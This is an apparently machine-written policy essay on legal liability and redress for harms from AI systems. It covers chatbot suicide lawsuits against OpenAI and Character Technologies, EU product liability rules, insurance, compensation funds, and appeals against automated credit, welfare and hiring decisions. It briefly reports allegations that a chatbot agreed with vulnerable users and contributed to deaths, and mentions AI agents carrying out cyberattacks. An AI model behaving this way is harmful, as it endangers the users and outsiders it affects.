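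Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI on claims that include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, and OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI already had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but did not use it for conversations about self-harm. This could help the family prove that a safer design was available. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It says he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, broke the terms of use by getting around safeguards, and received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

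In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with 11 other cases in San Francisco, over the Raine family's objection. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused challenges to the legal basis of the claims until another judge took charge, which postponed a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product. Lawyers for several of the other families blame design choices such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with the user. The litigation could last for years. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more.

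Some of the victims never used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, and lawsuits in state and federal court allege that ChatGPT contributed to both deaths. In April a federal judge refused to pause the case over Soelberg's suicide while the state case continued, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked at the request of his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Someone in danger may benefit more from a quick order like this than from damages several years later.

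State attorneys general have an easier task in one respect, because they can win a deception claim without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Any penalties would go mostly to the states, which can also ask for changes to the product.

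People who win a lawsuit may still go uncompensated if the defendant can't pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It hopes to sell the business and will close the service if no suitable buyer appears, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character Technologies' intellectual property. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims generally share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid. A family's compensation can therefore depend more on a richer co-defendant, such as Google, than on the company that ran the chatbot.

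### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon have an easier route to compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December.

Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this easier:

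1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the company to present it in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
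3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link, or both, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, but it can't exclude its liability by contract. The misconduct of a third party, such as a hacker, doesn't reduce what the company owes, though the injured person's own fault can.

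Under the presumption about safety rules, a breach of the AI Act can help a private claimant's case. If a system's developer never carried out a required risk assessment, a person injured by a danger the assessment was meant to catch would not have to prove the defect separately. But an amendment has delayed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, and with them some of the help that the new directive would give victims.

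The directive compensates only people, so a company hacked by an AI agent would get nothing under it. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim does not use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work at all. It does not cover free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

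A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Frontier developers will probably use this defence often, since they regularly find abilities in their models that they did not expect. The defence should be weaker for a model that the developer still hosts and updates, because the test also counts knowledge gained while the product remains under the developer's control.

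Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some will probably miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Finland will not allow companies to argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a company. Courts there should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and in some cases victims could sue the state for being late.

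### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped claimants who sue for fault under national law, including companies and victims of discrimination, whom the product rules mostly leave out. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit began. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the output, which outsiders can rarely prove because the link lies inside the model.

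The withdrawal has divided the parties that usually support the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when companies run harmful experiments. The centre-right's answer does not really meet this concern, because the AI Act lets officials fine a company but does not compensate anyone.

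### Whether English law is enough

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law needs no new liability rules for AI, because judges can extend existing principles case by case. For example, judges could draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records. When the cause of an injury cannot be proved scientifically, they have sometimes accepted proof that the defendant materially increased the risk.

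The taskforce is probably right that the courts will be able to decide these cases, but victims may not like the outcomes. It expects strict liability to apply only where AI forms part of a physical product, such as a car, although the Law Commission is reviewing how the law treats software. It also thinks a developer who releases a general-purpose model without suitable safeguards will rarely be liable for a criminal's misuse, and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubt this comparison because the misuse of a model can do far more damage. The law the taskforce describes would leave much of the cost with deployers and victims, an outcome the Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to.

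### How much care each rule produces

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how careful a company is. Suppose a developer's product might cause $100 million of harm to outsiders, and the developer can choose among four levels of care (the figures are invented).

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
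| Standard tests | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $3 million |
| Tests and live monitoring | $2 million | 0.8% | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Tests, monitoring and a second safety team | $4 million | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |

Under strict liability the developer bears both the cost of precautions and the expected harm, so it chooses monitoring, the option with the lowest total of the two. Under negligence it makes the same choice if the court knows that reasonable care includes monitoring. It then spends $2 million on monitoring and owes nothing if an accident still happens.

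The rules produce different results when the court sets the wrong standard. If judges accept standard tests as enough because most of the industry does no more, a developer under negligence will do only those tests, and outsiders will bear an expected loss of $2 million. This is a serious risk in AI, where good practice changes every few months. Under negligence, developers also don't pay for harm that remains after reasonable care. If the product earned $2.5 million before these costs, a careful developer would make a profit of $0.5 million under negligence and release it, although society would lose $0.3 million.

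Strict liability therefore seems better for harm to strangers, who have no contract with the developer and can't choose a safer product. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that they should extend it to advanced AI because no precaution can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. But courts usually exclude common activities, and more than a billion people use AI. Running hundreds of hacking agents in a test environment is much less common, so the argument is stronger for that than for an ordinary chatbot.

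Support for strict liability has grown since the Hugging Face breach. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and could push AI companies to compete with their customers. A developer that publishes its weights can't control what other people do with them, so unlimited liability might stop it from publishing. A developer that had to pay for every law firm's misuse of its model might prefer to sell legal services itself.

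Legislators have proposed narrower rules. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created liability only for mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, according to *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025). In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. California did enact AB 316, a small but useful change. Since January 2026, it has stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

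### Harm larger than a company can pay

Shavell pointed out that liability deters less when the harm exceeds the company's assets. In the example, a developer with $20 million would expect to lose only $1 million by taking no precautions. Adding standard tests would raise its total cost to $1.4 million, so it would rationally take no precautions, even under strict liability. The harm from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets.

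The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning an award beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer was also risking a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. If the catastrophe has probability *k* and would cause *U* of harm that nobody could collect, and the smaller accident has probability *s* of happening and leading to a successful claim, the award would be

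*(k × U) ÷ s*

Suppose a model had a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of such harm, an expected loss of $100 million. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance of happening, the punitive award would be $10 billion. A developer that expected this rule would have the right incentive before either event occurred.

Critics reply that a court can't put a dollar figure on a disaster that has not happened. Nobody could tell a jury with any confidence whether the chance was one in 10,000, one in 100,000 or one in a million, and the award would be $100 billion, $10 billion or $1 billion depending on the answer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, themselves reject a tax on AI risk because the risk can't feasibly be measured in advance. Weil can answer that a jury would at least have evidence from a real accident, including logs and expert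 testimony. That evidence would narrow the range, but the figure would probably still be a rough guess. A rough guess may still be better than ordinary damages, which count the uncollectable part of the harm as zero.

American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times the damage. A limit of nine times would allow $450 million. With a 1% chance of paying that, the developer would face an expected cost of only $4.5 million for a risk valued at $100 million.

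### Insurance and nuclear pools

Compulsory insurance could make the developer with $20 million take the same precautions as a richer one. If it had to buy $100 million of cover, and the insurer could see which precautions it took and set the premium at the expected harm, it would again face the totals in the table and choose monitoring. Unlike many auditors, an insurer also has its own money at stake when it inspects a client. But Weil and Arnold point out that insurance works only if developers can be held liable. If victims can't successfully sue, the insurer has nothing to pay, and its premiums won't reflect the danger.

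Insurers are reluctant to cover harm caused by AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Their main worry is that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at the same time, because thousands of businesses may depend on it. Some specialist firms sell AI cover, but its limits are far below the cost of a major cyberattack.

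Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This makes about $16 billion available in total, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs.

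A pool for frontier AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, and victims' compensation would not depend on one company's solvency. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than 90 reactors, so each would have to promise a much larger sum. Kierans and colleagues also note that capping liability does not limit the harm. The public carries the risk above the cap, which amounts to a subsidy. A legislature could reduce this subsidy by setting the cap high and raising it as models become more capable.

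### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. The United States created one for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose funds it, at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents. An injured person files a claim against the government. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

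A claim under the vaccine compensation scheme is easier to win than most lawsuits, but it often takes years. Congress set separate caps of $250,000 on compensation for a death and for pain and suffering, and has not raised them since 1986. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design, even if a safer design was possible. The flat tax that funds the scheme doesn't reward manufacturers for making safer vaccines, so the scheme relies on the FDA to push them to do so.

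A table of injuries would be hard to write for AI. Doctors know roughly which reactions a vaccine can cause and when they begin, but no one can list the ways a general-purpose model might contribute to a suicide. A fund would work better for mass losses with an identifiable source, such as a cyberattack by a developer's own agents. Logs could confirm who was responsible, and thousands of people with small losses could claim without a lawyer. The EU's directive allows member states to set up funds for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. Developers could pay a levy that is higher for those with worse incident records, which would preserve some of the incentive to prevent harm that a flat tax removes.

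### A safe harbour for audited companies

Legislators have proposed safe harbours for AI developers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass, would originally have given developers certified by private bodies a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would protect developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information and are not reckless.

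Haykel calls the protection a "carrot" that encourages companies to accept audits and disclose their practices, which could prevent some harm. A company may show an auditor more of its documents if it knows they will not be used against it. Small developers would also find it easier to get investment and insurance.

How much victims would lose under a safe harbour depends on the quality of the audit. In the example above, an auditor who required only standard tests would give the developer no reason to add monitoring, and outsiders would bear the expected loss of $2 million without compensation. Weil and Arnold argue that it would be historically unusual to grant such protection for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. Negligence law already lets a company use its good practices as evidence of reasonable care, so a safe harbour mainly adds certainty for the company.

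American medical device makers have had a form of safe harbour since 2008, when the Supreme Court barred most lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Medtronic had recalled its Sprint Fidelis heart wires in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them, because they could fracture and give patients painful shocks or fail to save them. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the patients' claims because of the Supreme Court's decision. Medtronic settled for $268 million the next year, without admitting liability, but the patients had lost most of their bargaining power. The FDA's review was far more demanding than any audit that frontier AI models now undergo.

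Complete immunity would therefore be premature while AI auditors lack agreed standards. A weaker version could protect audited developers only from punitive damages, and only if they had not hidden a known danger from the auditor. Injured people could still recover their actual losses, and companies would gain some certainty about the largest awards. But this would give up Weil's method of deterring catastrophes, so a legislature would need compulsory insurance or a strong regulator to deal with them instead.

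## Challenging a decision: explanation, complaint and appeal

Most mistaken decisions by AI systems cost the person concerned too little to justify a lawsuit. If a successful claim is worth *V*, the chance of success is *s* and the cost of bringing it is *C*, claiming makes financial sense only if

*s × V > C*

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses a borrower a loan, and she then pays another lender €600 more in interest. If she has an even chance of recovering the €600, any procedure that costs her more than €300 in fees and lost time is not worth using.

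Nadia, a hypothetical borrower, applies online for an €8,000 loan to buy a used car. The lender's software rejects her within seconds, mainly because her credit file lists someone else's unpaid phone bill. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the search for redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to the decision. Nadia could fail at any of these steps, and even starting the process is harder than it looks.

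### Finding out that software decided

Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on AI, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that failing to tell people when AI is involved takes away their right to a remedy. The EU's GDPR requires companies to tell people about significant decisions they make solely by automated means. The word "solely" long gave both companies in a case like Nadia's an excuse. The credit agency that calculated her score could say the lender made the decision, and the lender could say an employee had looked at the score.

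In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman, who asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. Under the ruling, Nadia can use her rights against the agency that scored her as well, although national courts still have to decide how strongly a lender relied on a score.

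EU member states had to apply a revised directive on consumer credit from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, a lender that refuses a consumer's loan application must say whether it used automated processing and explain how to contest the result, even if an employee also took part in the decision.

An American lender must tell Nadia within 30 days that it has refused her, and name any credit agency whose report it used. Federal credit law doesn't require it to mention AI. Colorado law will require this from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which focused on risk assessment and discrimination, with a narrower law covering automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about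 consumers. Particle News' *Colorado narrows its AI law and replaces 2024 rules* lists the main duties. Lenders and employers must give notice before they use such a tool, explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days and keep records for three years. People can also ask for corrections and human review.

### Getting reasons that help

An explanation helps Nadia if it leads her to the phone bill. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that an agency could say how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims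 a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Nadia might learn from such an explanation that she scored 570, that the lender required 600, and that she would have scored 625 without the unpaid bill. She would then know to check the bill.

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The lender must give Nadia the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A typical notice might list "delinquent past or present credit obligations", which is less precise than the European explanation, but she can get it without a dispute over trade secrets. This kind of notice may well be more useful to most people, because they receive it even if they don't know their rights.

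Complex models make both kinds of explanation less reliable. Lenders often use a second program to estimate which inputs mattered most. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular programs of this kind often give conflicting results for the same prediction. A lender could choose whichever program gives the least embarrassing reasons, so a regulator should require lenders to pick a method in advance and test whether changing the named inputs changes the decision.

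Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring tool. The deployer must explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The article formally began to apply in August 2026, but it depends on high-risk rules that legislators have postponed until December 2027, so Nadia probably can't rely on it before then. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so the delay matters less to borrowers than to job applicants when an employer uses a score but leaves the final choice to a manager.

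### Correcting the file and reopening the decision

In the EU, Nadia can require the agency to correct inaccurate data, normally within a month. In the United States, she can get a free copy of her credit report after the refusal and dispute the entry. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify. Such errors are common. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 Americans checked their credit reports. About one in five got an agency to change something, and for about one in 20 the change was large enough to suggest they could have borrowed more cheaply.

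Correcting the file does not reverse the refusal. In the EU, Nadia can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The new credit rules extend these rights to loan decisions that were only partly automated. US federal law gives her no right to human review, so she would have to apply again and hope that the lender had received the corrected report.

Britain changed its version of the GDPR in February 2026, when the main data provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Previously, companies could make significant decisions entirely by automated means in only a few situations, such as when a contract required it. Now they generally may, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A borrower like Nadia loses little,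 because lenders could already rely on the exception for contracts. The change matters more where no exception applied, because these safeguards are now the only protection. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, told the committee that his office had to write a code explaining how the safeguards should work in practice.

### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

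A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer just approves the software's decision. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that their presence can make a flawed system look safe.

Evidence from actual use partly supports this. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. More overruling would not necessarily have improved decisions. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared American bail judges' decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have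 done and 10% did better.

People are better at catching software's errors when they have information that it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for screening reports of child abuse showed some wrong risk scores because of a fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look at other records, so they could check the score against other information.

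An appeal can provide this kind of information, because Nadia can send proof that the phone bill isn't hers. American health insurance shows how much difference an appeal can make, and how few people try. According to the research organisation KFF, insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, in some cases with the help of algorithms. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed

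*0.117 × 0.817 = 9.6%*

of all refusals. The people who appealed probably had better cases than the rest, so nobody can assume that four in five refusals were wrong. But if even a fifth of the others were, more mistakes survived than appeals corrected.

It seems better for a reviewer to form a view of the evidence before seeing the software's result. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to do it. A regulator could check this by measuring how often reviewers change decisions and adding unannounced test cases with known errors. A reversal rate near zero would suggest either an excellent system or a meaningless review, and the regulator could tell which from the test cases.

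### Complaining and going to court

If the lender won't change its decision, Nadia's options depend heavily on where she lives. In the EU, she can complain for free to a data protection authority, which can order the lender or agency to comply but can't award her damages. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, she can also report a breach to the authority that supervises AI systems, though it doesn't have to settle her case. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to companies without deciding who is right. To get compensation, she generally has to go to court.

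| Law | Main rights for a refused borrower | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Explanation, correction and, for fully automated decisions, human review | Yes, through the courts, for financial or emotional harm she can prove |
| EU AI Act | Explanation, effectively from December 2027, and a complaint to an authority | None |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for the refusal | Actual losses, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages |
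| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Free report and investigation of disputed entries | Actual losses if the agency was careless; $100 to $1,000 or actual losses if it broke the law wilfully, plus possible punitive damages |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Not among these rights |
| UK GDPR | Information, a chance to respond, human review and correction | Yes, through the courts |

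The American sums are small, but a successful claimant can also recover her lawyer's fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer. But she may lose if she cannot prove that the mistake harmed her. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed claims for damages over the false label only from the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses.

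People with serious claims may be unable to afford to pursue them. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave an example in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. He struggled to find any way to complain other than suing, which he could not have afforded without the commission's help.

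### Robodebt

Individual appeals can also succeed without changing the system that made them necessary. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second could properly claim unemployment benefit for the second half. The software would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and calculate a debt. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but the legal problem would be the same if a sophisticated model had made that assumption.

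To dispute a debt, people had to find payslips that could be several years old, and many paid instead. Others appealed and won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings before a higher level of the tribunal, where a decision would have been public and more influential. It accepted the results in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

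A second test case succeeded in November 2019, when the government conceded that the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action had also begun, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, after a royal commission had revealed how much officials knew.

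### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud or overpaid childcare benefit between about 2005 and 2019. A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications officials should examine, and it treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who did these checks received no information about why the model had given someone a high score; without it, they could hardly correct the model's mistakes.

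Australia's tribunal had often sided with people who appealed, but Dutch courts mostly did not. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the rule of full repayment until October 2019. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but such recommendations aren't binding there, and the authority did not pay. Years of work by the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws brought the scandal to public attention. The government resigned in January 2021.

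Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. The authorities had recognised more than 40,000 by 2025, so these minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. Many families had lost their homes or jobs by then.

Stephenson told the committee that the British tax authority had tried to stop child benefit payments to people who had left the country, but that 63% of the people it identified had not left permanently. Some had flown out and returned by land through Ireland, so the travel records were incomplete. An official who saw a few hundred successful appeals with this explanation should have been able to suspect a fault in the data. The law could require an organisation to look for everyone affected once several appeals reveal the same error.

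### Group claims

Group claims can bring such an error before a judge even when no individual's loss would justify a lawsuit. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants, and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley, a black American over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination.

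Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if it did part of the screening for them. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. That group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

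The judge's order is preliminary, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. The case already shows the advantage of suing the supplier. The group can ask for data on how the same tool treated people across thousands of employers, whereas a single rejected applicant sees only one employer's decision. Those who win an age claim can recover lost pay, though proving who would have got which job will be difficult.

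The EU's AI Act lets consumer groups and other approved bodies bring collective claims for breaches that harm consumers. They can seek an order to stop the breach, or compensation where national law provides for it. The delay to the Act's high-risk duties also limits these claims, since an organisation can't breach a duty that doesn't yet apply.

### What existing complaint bodies achieve

If Nadia lives in Britain, she has a much better option than a court. She complains to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to answer, and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair in the circumstances, and its final decision binds the lender if she accepts it. If she doesn't, she can still sue. The ombudsman wouldn't usually order a lender to give her a loan, but it could make the lender reconsider using the correct facts, help correct her file and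 compensate her for distress and extra costs.

The EU's Digital Services Act created a weaker arrangement for disputes about online content, such as a platform's decision to delete a post or suspend an account. Software makes many of these decisions, and users can challenge them through private bodies certified by national regulators.

| | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | EU out-of-court bodies for content disputes |
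|---|---|---|
| Cost to the individual | Free | Free or a small fee; one large body charges €5 |
| Who pays | Financial firms, through a levy and a fee of £650 for most cases after the first three in a year | Mostly platforms; the same body charges them €95 a case |
| Effect of a decision | Binding on the firm if the consumer accepts | Not binding |
| Volume | 305,726 new complaints in the year to March 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes reviewed in the first half of 2025 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok |
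| Success rate | Roughly a third | 52% of closed cases |

The success rates don't show which system is fairer, because the two receive different kinds of complaint. The European figures are also tiny compared with the millions of decisions that users challenge within the platforms. Platforms must deal with the certified bodies in good faith, but they can decline to follow the bodies' decisions, just as the Dutch tax authority declined to follow the ombudsman's recommendation.

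The Treasury concluded in 2025 that the British ombudsman had sometimes acted as a second regulator by deciding large numbers of similar cases according to its own view of fairness. Lenders may then have to pay millions for conduct their regulator had accepted. This is a reasonable complaint, and the ombudsman should probably refer questions that affect a whole industry to the regulator. Individual cases should not have to wait years for the reply.

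### What an AI ombudsman would need

A new AI ombudsman should start with gaps such as hiring, where rejected applicants have no equivalent of the financial ombudsman. If it handled every complaint involving software, it would duplicate bodies that already work. Nadia's case belongs with the financial ombudsman, which could borrow technical staff. The new service should cover decisions that software influenced as well as those it made alone, or companies would add a token human to avoid its jurisdiction. It also needs power over software suppliers, because an employer may not know why a tool rejected an applicant.

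The ombudsman would need access to logs of the data used, the model version, its output and any changes staff made. It should be able to rerun the decision with corrected data. The AI Act will generally require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is too short, because a person may take longer to discover that AI was involved. Colorado's three years is a better minimum. Malcolm told the committee that his office was gaining the power to demand technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. An ombudsman could use the same power in cases its own staff can't resolve.

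The service should be able to make binding orders for a new decision, a correction and compensation. If a fault affects other people, the service should also be able to make the organisation find them and correct their cases. Robodebt could hardly have continued for two and a half years after Carney's first ruling if that ruling had triggered such a search. Because such an order would be costly, the organisation would need a right to challenge it in court.

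**Funding.** A service that depends on annual grants may have too little money to help many people. Stephenson said that the equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. Suppose that organisations make 50 million automated decisions a year within the new ombudsman's remit, and one in 1,000 leads to a complaint. Charging the organisations £650 a case would raise £32.5 million. It would also reward companies that make fewer mistakes or settle early. But it would let activists or claims firms punish a company by filing thousands of weak complaints, which AI tools now make very cheap to write. The financial ombudsman has charged professional representatives up to £250 a case since April 2025, while ordinary consumers still pay nothing. An AI ombudsman could do the same from the start.

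### The Joint Committee's findings and the government's position

*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises a September report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee found that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy, because people in Britain often don't know how organisations use it to make decisions and lack effective ways to challenge the results. It wants organisations to disclose their use of AI systems that can significantly affect people. Rijo reports that they would also have to give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of each system's purpose. The committee asked for stronger rules on automated decisions and warned that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement.

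It also proposes a single independent body as the central contact for concerns about AI, with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. This would help people like the Uber Eats driver, who did not know where to go. But the summary does not mention a power to award compensation or reverse a decision. Without one, a person could complain easily but still need to go to court to obtain either.

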